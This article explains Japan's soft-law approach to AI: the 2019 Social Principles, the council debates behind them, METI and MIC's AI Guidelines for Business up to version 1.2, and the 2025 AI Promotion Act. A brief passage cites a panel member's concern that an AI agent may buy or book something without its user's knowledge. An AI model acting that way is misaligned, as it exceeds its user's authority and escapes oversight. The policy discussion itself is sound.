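# Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (2019) and AI Guidelines for Business (2024)

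## Society 5.0 and the 2019 Social Principles (2016–2019)

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI and the AI Guidelines for Business set out how the Japanese government expects people to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body under the Cabinet Office, adopted the Social Principles in March 2019. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published the Guidelines for Business in April 2024 together with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), and the two ministries last revised them in March 2026. Neither document is legally binding, though in November 2026 the government outlined binding rules, with penalties, for the most advanced AI.

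Lawyers call such guidance soft law because it states what a government expects but has no legal force and carries no penalty. Hard law is legislation that imposes duties the state can enforce. In *報告書2019（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方* (2019), Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) explained to a commenter on its own AI principles that readers should not apply a soft-law text to the letter as they would a statute.

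### Society 5.0

Society 5.0 is named as the fifth stage of human society. The web page *Society 5.0*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, lists the first four as hunting, farming, industrial and information societies, the last of which is the present one. In the 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan of 22 January 2016, the Cabinet used the name for the society it wanted Japan to become. The plan defines Society 5.0 as "a human-centered society" that reconciles economic development with solving social problems by closely joining cyberspace and physical space. *Society 5.0 Envisioned on the Frontispiece* (2023), from the education and science ministry (MEXT), explains that this starts with people gathering data in the physical world and storing it in cyberspace, for instance on supercomputers.

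Society 5.0 was economic policy as much as science policy. Hitachi's *Japan's Science and Technology Policies for Addressing Global Social Challenges* recounts that the government wrote it into its main economic and fiscal policy for 2016 and then into its growth strategy. The government wanted to address Japan's low birth rate and ageing population, shortage of workers, emptying rural areas and rising public spending. Japan faced these problems earlier than other countries, and the Social Principles describe AI as a key technology for dealing with them.

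In June 2018, an official asked a council of experts which sort of society Japan should aim for, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第２回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). He drew Society 5.0 on an axis with efficiency and economic growth at one end and kindness, regional revival and coexistence at the other.

### The council

That council, which had partly diplomatic origins, was drafting the Social Principles. At a G7 meeting in Takamatsu in 2016, Japan's communications minister presented a first set of principles for AI developers, and in 2017 G7 ministers took up "human-centric AI" as a shared vision. The Cabinet Office and five ministries then convened experts to write principles under that name, which Japan could bring to the G7 and the OECD, the economic organisation of mostly rich countries.

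Osamu Sudoh, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, chaired the council. His deputy was Hiroaki Kitano, president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, who also led the AI task force of Keidanren, the main business federation. Of the 25 people on the final list, eleven held posts at companies, including Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and Yahoo Japan. The lawyers included Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio University. Several members did AI research, and one, Hiroshi Yamakawa of the media company Dwango, worked on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle unfamiliar problems of all kinds instead of doing one job.

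Maruyama (2023), in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*, ran a quantitative text analysis on the minutes of the council's eight sessions in 2018 to trace the topics of each session and how the principles grew out of them. (This is M. Maruyama, not the council member Hiroshi Maruyama.) Readers who want the arguments themselves need to consult the minutes.

Much of the first session, on 8 May 2018, was about Japan being behind in AI. Kitano compared the country to a football team 5–0 down in an away match, according to the Cabinet Office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). Yutaka Matsuo, who headed the Japan Deep Learning Association, thought that nothing the council wrote would matter unless Japanese industry won. Ohya pointed out that no other government would accept principles that Japan offered because they helped Japanese firms, so the council needed fine words that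 still worked in Japan's favour. Koichi Hori, an AI researcher, would have preferred to leave winning and losing aside and ask what was good for humanity.

Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan wanted to remove "human-centric" from the title, arguing that humans make everything artificial and are already at its centre. Sudoh and the computer scientist Hiroshi Nakagawa replied that Europeans and Americans think of AI as a tool and would find the phrase natural. The title kept the phrase, and the idea of AI as a tool also remained.

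### Whether to plan for general AI

The council discussed general AI early on. Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks, a Japanese deep-learning company, drafted the company's written opinion for the first session, *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018). He wrote that people used "AI" to mean general AI, information systems of any kind, or systems that learn statistically from data, and that switching between these meanings in a debate would cause confusion. He described general AI as a hypothesis with no technical path in sight. He saw some use in discussing it, but thought arguments that started from fiction could distract people from risks that might really occur. His example was a story by an MIC team about family life in the 2030s, which included a humanlike household robot.

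At the second session, Maruyama grouped general AI with Astro Boy and the Terminator and advised the council to give it low priority. He was far more worried about ordinary digital systems. He argued that whoever controls the flow of data can steer what people buy and believe, and that a government can use the same means to stabilise its rule.

Ohya agreed about the priority but not about what followed from it. He argued that the risks of general AI were uncertain because it did not yet exist, and that this uncertainty was a reason to prepare. If lawmakers waited, a system could run out of control as soon as someone built it, with no rules in place. He also made a legal argument that holds regardless of one's view of the technology. If general AI were exempt from the rules, companies would start calling their products general AI, and the state would have to prove that they were not. He therefore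 thought the council should keep general AI within its assumptions, even if only minimally.

Others touched on the subject. Ryota Kanai, who ran an AI start-up and believed that machines could one day be conscious, complained that talk of a "singularity" tended to become a matter of faith. He wanted academics to study how likely the various scenarios were. Ataka thought preventing misuse was more important than preventing runaway AI, and proposed a ban in principle on AI weapons. Yamakawa, the member closest to the subject, is not on the attendance list for either session.

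Two members also described how people could lose control even without general AI. Nakagawa reminded the council of flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before anyone understands why. Ohya explained the problem this creates for negligence law, which requires that a person could have foreseen the harm and avoided it. Opaque machine learning makes harm harder to foresee, and speed makes it harder to avoid, since an automated trade happens too fast for anyone to stop it as a driver would stop a wandering ox cart. If neither condition is met and no new rule replaces them, the victim bears the loss.

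The remedies he listed ranged from criminal penalties, strict liability and compulsory insurance to guidelines, public shaming and doing nothing. The council's own principles were at the soft end of that range. Legislation was the most certain remedy but was slow to write and change. He also warned against having no law. Drones had flown unregulated in Japan until problems arose, and the government then imposed strict rules that took great effort to loosen. Light legislation in advance might protect an industry from such a reaction.

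### The text

The result, the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, is short and built in layers. It opens by declining to define AI strictly. The council counted "highly complex information systems in general" as AI, which is close to the broad meaning that Maruyama had told it not to call AI. One advantage of this breadth is that it covers general AI, if anyone builds it, and so leaves no room for the exemption that Ohya feared.

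The Social Principles begin with three values. Under dignity, the council rejected a society in which people depend too much on AI or use it to control human behaviour for the sake of efficiency. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers creating new businesses, narrowing social gaps and acting on the environment.

The Social Principles then describe five changes that would turn Japan into an "AI-Ready Society", one adapted to the use of AI. Keidanren's task force had been using the same phrase.

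- Human potential: people learn what AI can and cannot do, including how bias enters data through statistics, social conditions or malice.
- Social systems: health care, finance, transport and energy become flexible enough to exchange data and absorb new technology.
- Industrial structures: companies compete fairly, working styles loosen and investors back start-ups.
- Innovation systems: universities, firms and the public do research together, with data in a form that AI can analyse.
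- Governance: government, industry, researchers and citizens keep revising the other four, and listen to people who have trouble making themselves heard.

The seven principles are the third layer:

1. Human-centric: the use of AI must not infringe constitutional or international human rights. People decide for themselves how to use it, and those who develop, supply and use AI answer for the consequences.
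2. Education and literacy: everyone, from young children to the elderly, has the chance to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science.
3. Privacy: the more sensitive the personal data, the stronger the protection, and individuals have a real part in managing their own.
4. Security: society weighs benefits against risks, does research on the risks and manages them.
5. Fair competition: no country or company may use a dominant position in AI to collect data unfairly or infringe sovereignty.
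6. Fairness, accountability and transparency: AI must not lead to unjustified discrimination, and people receive explanations that suit the case, for example of when AI is in use and where its data come from.
7. Innovation: data move across borders, researchers share computing power, and the government reforms regulations that stand in the way.

The fifth principle clearly reflects the anxieties of the first session. The seventh is the only one with an instruction about regulation, which is to reduce obstacles.

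The principles place few duties on companies. The council addressed them to society, "especially state legislative and administrative bodies", and they concern the social frameworks of schools, markets and public administration. Council of Europe's *Japanʼs AI Strategy and Society Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2020), a set of slides for the organization's AI committee, more bluntly describes the seven principles as what "government shall provide to the nation".

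A separate, very short part of the Social Principles covers developers and business operators. They should write their own principles for developing and using AI, in line with the document's values and seven principles, and comply with them. The council gave them no model text, deadline or body to report to. Many countries and companies were drafting such rules at the time, so the council hoped for a quick international consensus and an exchange of results in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework".

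The adopted text contains no commitment to legislate, and the OECD's policy database, in its entry *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025), lists the principles as non-binding and still active. While the text was a draft, the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei had reported that companies would have to explain decisions made by their AI, and that the government would use the principles as a basis for legislation. Science & Technology Office Tokyo's *Japan to hold companies accountable for AI decisions* reproduces the article.

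### What the public consultation changed

Japan's Cabinet Office asked for comments on the draft between 15 January and 14 February 2019. It received 115 comments, 92 from ten organisations and 23 from eight individuals. The Cabinet Office's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する対応（案）* (2019) summarises the comments and proposes replies.

BSA, a trade association of software companies, argued that the security principle should not make an absolute statement about AI's ability to cope with rare events and deliberate attacks, because the text had to last. The Cabinet Office agreed to soften the sentence, and the final version says it is "not always possible" for AI to respond appropriately. BSA also found the demand for explanations too prescriptive and wanted only an assessment of what level of explanation would be right, but the demand stayed in the text.

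The bankers' association, the electronics industry association JEITA and Fujitsu all complained that the definition of AI was too broad and vague. Their complaints had no effect, and the Cabinet Office answered that the council had already debated the matter at length.

One private individual proposed two more principles. The first would have ensured a diversity of AI systems, since identical systems reacting the same way at the same moment could throw society into confusion. The second would have ruled out feedback loops among networked AIs, which can end destructively. The Cabinet Office replied that the security principle already contained the idea. That principle does include a warning against depending on one or a few types of AI, which the Cabinet Office justified by the need for resilience in attacks and accidents, but it does not mention feedback loops.

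### Control and danger

When the council wrote about control, it meant control over people. It said that nobody should use AI to direct human behaviour or manipulate other people's decisions, which is Maruyama's worry about digital systems, not Ohya's about general AI. The council assumed that humans control AI, which it treated as a tool. In its view, people still have to set the objectives and answer the question "What are we using AI for?" even when they hand complex processes to AI. The text contains no provision for a system that pursues an objective nobody gave it, or for a human's power to stop such a system.

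JEITA had nearly asked for that. It wanted humans to be able to step in, depending on how mature the technology was and how much it affected society. The Cabinet Office suggested adding something on human governance. In the adopted text, people "must judge and decide for themselves how to use" AI. That covers the decision to use a system but does not address what happens once it is running.

The Social Principles discuss danger from AI itself mainly in the security principle, where the concern is that an unreliable system will respond badly to a rare event or an attacker. The document's gravest phrase, "the survival of humankind", appears in its first sentence and refers to the threat from environmental problems, economic disparity and resource depletion, which AI is meant to help society overcome.

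The council therefore wrote nothing about the risks of AI that escapes human control or deceives the people in charge of it, AI more capable than humans, or AI that helps someone build a weapon. It also left out Ataka's ban on military use.

The council was aware of the question of control. At its first session it heard about an earlier Cabinet Office report that had raised the need to keep AI from becoming uncontrollable, and about MIC's 2017 draft guidelines for developers, which listed controllability among nine principles. Yasuo Kuniyoshi, a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, told his colleagues that controllability was much harder than it sounded and that existing technology could not deliver it. The Cabinet Office's notes for the second session included advice to take such technical immaturity into account. This may be why the council left controllability out of its principles,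 although the fact that the problem was unsolved was an equally good reason to include it.

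## How the principles became the AI Guidelines for Business (2019–2024)

The Social Principles told companies to write their own rules for AI but gave them no model. Members of one industry group tried to turn the principles into in-house procedures and concluded that they needed practical guidelines to do so. In METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), a group of lawyers, AI specialists, company staff and consumer representatives considered whether law or guidance should fill this gap.

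### Why METI chose guidance

The government's AI strategy had asked ministries to look at regulation, standards, guidelines and audits, to make Japanese industry more competitive and AI more acceptable to the public. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a binding AI regulation, with checks on high-risk systems before sale and penalties for breaches. METI's experts published their response to the strategy's request on 9 July 2021, and judged that binding requirements across all sectors were "unnecessary at the moment" in Japan.

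They argued that AI changes faster than legislators can write rules, and that detailed rules discourage companies from trying new things. Both problems would ease, they said, if the state set goals and let companies decide how to meet them. The Social Principles already set goals, but they were too abstract for daily work, so companies needed guidance on how to apply them. They argued that this guidance should be voluntary, because making it binding would also discourage companies from trying new things.

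The last step has the weakest support. The experts relied on comments that companies and trade associations had made to the European Commission in 2020, and on a government handbook meant to teach consumers about AI. None of the companies favoured binding rules for every use of AI, but many accepted them in theory for high-risk uses and argued mainly about which uses to include. Their comments are therefore good evidence against a law covering all AI, but much weaker evidence against a law covering dangerous uses in any sector.

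In a survey of consumers by BEUC, the European consumer organisation, 43% felt that they received too little information about AI. METI's experts accepted that a handbook could not solve this if companies withheld the information, and saw this as another reason for guidelines.

They did leave room for binding rules on particular uses. They wanted the regulators of cars and health care to keep making the rules for their own fields, and they thought any law should target a use of AI, not a technology. For example, phone owners can choose whether to unlock their phones with face recognition, but people filmed by street cameras that use it have no such choice.

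The experts also used "AI" to mean only "weak AI", which does particular tasks. Their case for soft law therefore did not cover general AI, which Ohya had wanted the Social Principles to take into account.

They admitted that companies might have too little reason to follow voluntary guidelines. To address this, they suggested publicity and extra points in government procurement for companies that respect AI principles. They listed monitoring and enforcement among the issues to address later.

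### Agile governance

The preference for goals over rules came from another METI body, the Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0, set up in 2019. At the end of July 2021, METI published the group's theory, called agile governance, in *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* (METI, 2021).

The study group predicted that in Society 5.0 systems would change constantly, more of what happens would be hard to predict or control, and it would be harder to tell who was responsible. Rules that lawmakers fixed in advance would soon stop fitting the facts. The group proposed a continuous cycle instead, which companies, regulators and communities can all run:

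1. Analyse the conditions and risks.
2. Set goals.
3. Design the system, including the organisation and rules around the technology.
4. Operate and monitor it, and tell the people it may affect about its aims, risks and remedies.
5. Evaluate whether it meets the goals.
6. Improve it.

The system's operators redesign it if it misses its goals. When outside conditions change, they return to the analysis and may also have to change the goals. For example, an employer whose hiring software rejects too many good candidates can adjust the software, but if society's idea of fair hiring changes, the employer needs a new goal.

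Companies have the largest role in this scheme because they have the most information about what they do. The study group thought outsiders, including governments, would find it increasingly difficult to understand and monitor companies' activities, so companies should help design, monitor and enforce the rules. One objection is that the same lack of information prevents outsiders from knowing whether a company is governing itself well.

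The study group had partly answered this in its first report, in 2020. It wanted companies to explain how they pursue the goals, with external audits where the risk justified them, and it wanted the state to require or reward disclosure. It also wanted penalties large enough to make compliance worthwhile, except for risks that a company cannot avoid even with its best efforts, because punishment would then create no further incentive. After an accident of that kind, the group wanted investigators to look for the cause and said the state could defer prosecution to obtain information.

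In the study group's version of agile governance, legislation could set the goals and the state could punish companies that ignored them. For AI, however, METI's experts took the goals from the non-binding Social Principles and recommended only voluntary guidelines across sectors. They kept the theory's flexibility but left out most of the pressure that was supposed to make it work.

### The three earlier guidelines

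MIC already had two sets of guidelines, and METI added a third. MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) announced the first, the Draft AI R&D Guidelines. A panel of outside experts wrote the draft for developers and for international discussion. In *Towards AI Network Society*, the ministry official Tsuchiya (2018) listed the draft's nine principles: collaboration between systems, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability.

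Keeping AI controllable was therefore a separate principle in 2017, but the draft asked developers only to "pay attention to" it. An earlier Japanese proposal, quoted in a 2016 column by the research institute IIMA, had aimed "to secure the human controllability" of networked AI. The 2017 wording may be softer because the panel also wanted to avoid placing an excessive burden on developers.

MIC's second text, the AI Utilization Guidelines of August 2019, was mainly for people who use AI or supply it as a service. MIC's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) presented it as practical help for companies writing the rules that the Social Principles called for. Controllability was not among its ten principles, but human intervention still appeared as a point under "proper utilization" and again under fairness. For self-driving vehicles, for example, the ministry wanted companies to share the conditions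 for switching control from the AI to a human. The ministry also warned that connecting AI systems could create and amplify risks. A private commenter on the Social Principles had asked for something similar, without success.

METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.0* (2021), which dealt with management, came out on the same day as the experts' report. Version 1.1 followed in January 2022. According to the OECD's *AI Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1*, the guidelines were meant to put the Social Principles into practice, with guidance for those who operate AI systems as well as those who develop them. METI gave companies goals for action and hypothetical examples of how to meet them.

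A company that wanted to follow official advice in 2022 therefore had to read the Social Principles and three other texts from two ministries, with overlapping lists of principles.

### Generative AI and the rewrite

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer programs, prompted the ministries to merge the three sets of guidelines. On 26 May 2023 the government's AI Strategy Council published a summary of AI issues and called for a review of the existing guidelines, according to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024). The council's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, had taken part in the discussions on the Social Principles. The METI official 飯野 writes in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (2024) that the council wanted to promote AI but also saw a need for "guardrails" against its risks.

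MIC and METI each used an expert body for the work. Osamu Sudoh, who had chaired the council behind the Social Principles, led MIC's body, and Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo led METI's. According to MIC and METI's *Outline of the draft “AI Guidelines for Business”* (2024), the ministries also sought the views of about 100 people from companies, universities, civic organisations and consumer groups.

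The public could comment on the draft from 20 January to 19 February 2024. MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the “(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business”* (2024) reports 3,947 opinions, about 34 times the number of comments on the Social Principles five years earlier. The software association BSA responded again.

The two expert bodies discussed the opinions at a joint meeting on 14 March, and the ministries published version 1.0 on 19 April 2024. The consultation did not change the basic design, as the January draft already had the layers, roles and ten principles that the Guidelines for Business have today.

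### Layers, roles and tools

MIC and METI arranged the Guidelines for Business in three layers, which they label "why", "what" and "how". The "why" is the three values from the Social Principles, and the "what" is the ten principles and a chapter for each role. Both are in the main part. The "how" is a separate appendix of practical methods and examples.

In MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), the ministries define the roles as follows:

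- An AI developer builds and trains AI models and may continue to adjust them after release.
- An AI provider puts AI into a product, service or business process and supplies it to others.
- An AI business user uses AI in the course of its business.

One company can hold more than one role. Public bodies count as businesses for this purpose, so a city that uses AI to process applications is a business user.

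The ministries left data providers and non-business users out of the scope of the Guidelines for Business, although MIC had included data providers and consumers in its 2019 guidelines. Data providers are the companies and individuals who supply the data from which AI learns. Whoever develops, provides or uses the AI is responsible for those data. Non-business users are people who use AI privately and people whom a company's AI benefits or harms. The narrower scope gives each company a clearer list of tasks. It also means that the people most exposed to a bad decision appear in the Guidelines only as people whose interests companies should consider.

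How much a company should do depends on the risk, which the ministries measure by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. They warn that too many precautions can discourage the use of AI or reduce its benefits. MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026) adds that companies may take their limited resources into account. A small firm can therefore do less than a large one, even if its system could cause as much harm.

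The appendix includes a checklist by MIC and METI for all three roles, with nine questions in version 1.0. Seven cover the principles that each company should apply itself, such as respecting privacy and obeying the relevant laws. The other two cover whether the company has policies on AI governance and privacy, and whether it has considered specific ways to achieve all this. A worksheet helps with the last question, and companies involved with the most advanced AI have a further checklist.

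METI's experts had been wary of such a checklist in 2021. Companies had told them that even a voluntary one could become an obligation in practice, and the experts feared that inexperienced firms would feel bound to answer every item. The ministries offer their checklist only as a summary of the principles.

### From seven principles to ten

The ministries rearranged the Social Principles with the help of the earlier guidelines and of foreign texts such as the OECD's AI principles.

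| Guidelines for Business | Social Principles | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-centric | Human-centric | Each company |
| 2. Safety | No separate principle | Each company |
| 3. Fairness | Fairness, accountability and transparency | Each company |
| 4. Privacy protection | Privacy | Each company |
| 5. Ensuring security | Security | Each company |
| 6. Transparency | Fairness, accountability and transparency | Each company |
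| 7. Accountability | Fairness, accountability and transparency | Each company |
| 8. Education and literacy | Education and literacy | Companies with society |
| 9. Ensuring fair competition | Fair competition | Companies with society |
| 10. Innovation | Innovation | Companies with society |

Splitting the sixth social principle into three makes sense because a company can meet one part and fail another, for example by clearly explaining a biased system. In version 1.2, fairness means working to eliminate harmful bias and deciding whether any that remains is tolerable. Transparency means keeping records and giving people information, although the ministries do not expect companies to reveal algorithms or source code, which Japanese industry had wanted to protect. Accountability means taking responsibility, legally and in practice, and includes naming a person who answers for the system.

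The AI Guidelines for Business separated safety from security, as both of MIC's earlier guidelines had done. Security covers attacks that alter or stop an AI system, while safety covers harm, intended or not, to people's lives, bodies, minds and property, and to the environment.

Controllability, which had its own heading in 2017, is now part of safety. In version 1.2, the ministries ask companies to ensure that humans can control AI "as necessary", with regular monitoring, taking into account how serious and likely the harm from its use or from "unintended AI behaviors" would be. They also ask companies to stay within the range of what they can control. Developers in 2017 had only to "pay attention" to controllability, but companies that develop, provide or use AI should now "ensure" it. However, the safety question in the version 1.0 checklist does not mention human control, so a company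 that relied on the checklist alone could overlook it.

### An example: screening job applicants

Version 1.0 came with several worked cases. In MIC and METI's recruitment case, a model reads the text of job applicants' entry sheets and judges whether they should pass. The model uses XGBoost, a common technique that combines many simple decision trees. The developer is an AI development department, the provider is a recruitment-AI team in the personnel department, and the business users are the recruiters.

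In this case, the provider has a say in how the developer collects and labels the training data and tests the model's performance. The provider sets up the service so that a human, the recruiter, makes the final decision on each applicant.

The principles in version 1.2 imply further tasks for each role. The developer should look for bias in the training data. If past recruiters favoured men, a model that learns from their decisions may do the same. Deleting gender from the data may not help because, as the ministries point out, a model can infer it from related information. The developer should also record where the data came from and how the model was trained.

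The provider should tell recruiters what the model can and cannot do and which uses are improper. It should find out what explanations recruiters need and tell the developer. If the provider retrains the model on its own data, it should also check the retrained model's safety.

The employer should use the model only as the provider intended and tell applicants that AI is involved. Its recruiters have to guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much. The ministries suggest that people work out their own reasons before they approve an AI's judgement. Otherwise the recruiter's final decision is a formality. The employer should also have a way to hear about mistakes and deal with them.

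If the developer does nothing, the provider cannot describe the model's limits accurately and the recruiter cannot tell a sound score from a biased one, which undermines their own precautions. The state cannot punish the developer for ignoring the Guidelines for Business, but the provider could hold the developer to its promises if the two companies had divided their responsibilities by contract, as the ministries advise. Existing law still applies, including the Act on the Protection of Personal Information if anyone mishandles applicants' data.

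The main sanction the ministries mention for an employer that does nothing is the loss of business opportunities, which they warn may follow if society finds a company's efforts inadequate. That threat is credible when customers can see what went wrong, but a rejected applicant learns that software scored the entry sheet only if the employer chooses to disclose it.

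## The voluntary approach in practice (2024–2026)

The state cannot punish a company for ignoring the Guidelines for Business. A company may still follow them because of existing law, contracts, public procurement, its reputation or the risk of a lawsuit, but the evidence for these pressures is uneven.

### Why a company might comply

Existing law is the best-documented pressure. In February 2025 the government's AI Strategy Council and a study group on AI regulation published an interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (Cabinet Office, 2025), with a table of risks and the statutes that apply to them. If a self-driving car malfunctions and injures someone, the Road Transport Vehicle Act and the Product Liability Act apply, among others. Labour law and the Act on the Protection of Personal Information cover biased hiring decisions. The report also cites criminal cases in which people put celebrities' faces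 into pornographic videos, made a computer virus with generative AI, or used it to create a fictitious woman for a scam.

Only one row of the table lists "none" under applicable law. It concerns the fear that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence and that social disorder might follow.

Companies have to obey any statute that applies to them, with or without the Guidelines. The Guidelines add most when they recommend precautions that no law requires, such as naming a person responsible for an AI system, so the pressure to take those precautions has to come from something other than the law.

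A company can make a recommendation binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract. MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) distinguishes contracts for using a general-purpose service, for customising a system and for developing a new one. A buyer presumably has least influence over the terms of a general-purpose service. Some evidence suggests that companies use the Guidelines this way. *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点* (2025), slides by the secretariat of MIC's AI governance panel, reports an October 2025 survey in which ten responses mentioned consulting the Guidelines when settling contracts, quality control and similar matters with other companies or departments.

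The Guidelines for Business have a formal link to government procurement. In May 2025 the government adopted a guideline on how its own staff should buy and use generative AI, and MIC and METI state that the Guidelines for Business were taken into account in drafting it. This gives companies that sell to the state, but not others, a commercial reason to know the Guidelines.

Reputation is harder to assess. The ministries warn of lost business, and a case in MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）* (2026), the appendix to the current version, seems to support the warning. A recruitment service used AI to predict which applicants would drop out or turn down a job offer. It had explained this poorly to the students concerned, and for a time its terms did not provide for their consent to sharing the information. The service closed after the practice was criticized, but the lack of consent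 was also a legal problem, so reputation may not have been the only cause.

Courts could also treat the Guidelines as a standard of care, a measure of what a careful company would have done. Negligence law requires that a risk be foreseeable, as Ohya described in 2018, and a company would struggle to call a risk unforeseeable if two ministries had published it together with precautions. But the company could reasonably reply that the ministries do not require anyone to carry out everything in the appendix, and that they describe the Guidelines as only one of the references a company should use. A court would still have to decide which precautions were reasonable in the case before it. METI has a study group on civil liability for AI, and the ministries plan to reflect its conclusions in the Guidelines.

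### Three revisions

The ministries call the Guidelines a living document. The METI official 永野, in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向* (2025), said they are updated once or twice a year, with no fixed schedule. Version 1.01, of 22 November 2024, mainly updated details. Version 1.1, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025), followed on 28 March 2025. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) explains that the appendix to version 1.1 covered AI that writes program code and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

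Version 1.1 did not define AI agents, mentioned higher productivity as their only benefit and covered their risks only in a footnote. When the secretariat asked panel members for comments in October 2025, many wanted more on agents. One pointed out that an agent may buy or book something without its user's knowledge.

Version 1.2, of 31 March 2026, has definitions of both agents and physical AI, a category that includes robots and self-driving cars:

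- An AI agent is an AI system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". Autonomy can be partial, so software that still checks some steps with its user may count.
- Physical AI takes in information through sensors, processes it with an AI model, works out how to achieve objectives that humans have set, and acts "without human intervention".

The definition of physical AI changed late. On 12 March, the ministries' summary of the changes, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), still included physical action through motors or other actuators in the definition. Physical action, which distinguishes a robot from software with a camera, is not mentioned in the English translation of the final definition.

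One of the new examples in the appendix is an airline's AI travel agent. A customer says what they want, and the agent suggests a destination, looks for seats and books the flight through an outside reservation system. If it misunderstands the customer, it can buy the wrong ticket rather than just give a bad answer, as a chatbot would. The ministries advise providers to give an agent only the permissions it needs, limit the tools and systems it can reach, and include a point at which a human decides. Companies that use agents should regularly check the record of what the agents did. Asking an agent for its reasons is a poor substitute because, as the ministries warn developers, a language model's stated reasons are merely plausible and do not explain how it reached its decision.

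Descriptions of the change on human involvement vary. The Japanese company TIMEWELL wrote in one article that version 1.2 "made Human-in-the-Loop design explicit", which could sound like a new requirement. In another, it advised readers to think of the new version as "expanded description", not an upgrade.

The official texts recommend human involvement but do not require it. In December 2025 the secretariat proposed making human approval compulsory for an agent's high-risk operations. By March 2026 the ministries were calling a mechanism for human judgement "important". In the final main text, they ask companies to "consider implementing timely human interventions" so that AI does not produce unfair results by deciding alone. A company that considers a human check and decides against it has still followed this recommendation. The ministries use the stronger word "ensure" for people's general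 ability to control AI, but not for a human decision before each risky act. Because the document is non-binding, even a "compulsory" approval would have had no legal force.

In a footnote to the appendix, the ministries also write that human monitoring alone may well fail once agents interact with one another at high speed, and they want research on AI systems that monitor each other. Nakagawa raised the same problem in 2018 with his example of flash crashes.

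The ministries mentioned multi-agent systems only briefly in version 1.2 because they left a fuller treatment for the next fiscal year or later.

### The AI Promotion Act

The same February 2025 interim report explained why Japan needed a law as well as guidelines. Yutaka Matsuo chaired both the council and the study group. The study group had met since August 2024 and heard from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary and Preferred Networks.

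Like METI's experts in 2021, the study group valued guidelines for their speed and their lighter effect on innovation. It also saw that guidelines may depend on companies' own efforts, whereas penalties let the state compel them to act. A law that states duties without penalties lies in between, and the experts expected it to have some effect on companies simply because the duties were in a statute.

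They concluded that the state should respect companies' autonomy and regulate only problems that it could not expect voluntary efforts to solve. For medical devices, self-driving cars and essential services, they said ministries should begin with existing laws.

Guidelines could not, however, give officials the information they needed about how companies were developing and using AI and what had caused any serious accident. Officials needed the companies' cooperation to get it, so the Cabinet Office's report recommended a legal basis for requesting that cooperation. The experts wanted this to cover foreign companies, which supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. Exempting them would also have put Japanese competitors at a disadvantage.

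Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. Article 16 directs the state to investigate how AI is developed and used, including cases in which improper use has infringed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI must cooperate with the state's measures. The Act contains no penalties, even for companies that breach this duty.

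The Guidelines for Business remain the work of the two ministries, and the Act did not give them legal force. A company does not breach the Act merely by ignoring them, but officials who advise a company under Article 16 could still use them to show what it should change. Article 13 provides for a separate government guideline, which the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025. That guideline addresses everyone involved with AI and also aims to encourage voluntary efforts.

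### How many companies use the Guidelines

The survey of 16–31 October 2025 covered member companies of five industry bodies, including the Japan Deep Learning Association and the AI Governance Association. The panel's secretariat reported that 81% knew the Guidelines and 46% used them. The most common use, with 41 responses, was writing or updating internal rules. Thirty had recommended the Guidelines within their organisation, 23 had used them to identify their most important risks, and 11 had trained staff with them. Fujitsu made a set of karuta, a traditional Japanese card game, based on the ten principles and used it with employees and school pupils.

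These figures probably overstate how widely Japanese companies use the Guidelines, since members of an AI governance association are likely to know more about the subject than most. The figures also measure use rather than effect, so a company that circulated the Guidelines and changed nothing else could still count as a user.

The version 1.2 appendix has more detailed evidence, with ten companies and the city of Kobe describing how they govern AI. Their accounts show that large organisations can put the advice into practice. But these organisations all had governance practices to report, so their accounts reveal little about other organisations.

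Companies and panel members complained that the Guidelines were too long, hard to search and vague, with words such as "appropriate" that left readers unsure what to do. Some wanted to know where a company of their size should start. Others thought companies had too little reason to comply, and one suggested rewards for those that did.

The ministries mainly addressed the complaints about readability. METI drafted a guide for beginners, and MIC planned a chatbot to help companies find the passages they need. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) considers the Guidelines more usable as a result. These tools help companies that want to comply and do not know how, but they give unwilling companies no incentive. The secretariat suggested an award for good practice to provide one.

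### The argument over soft law

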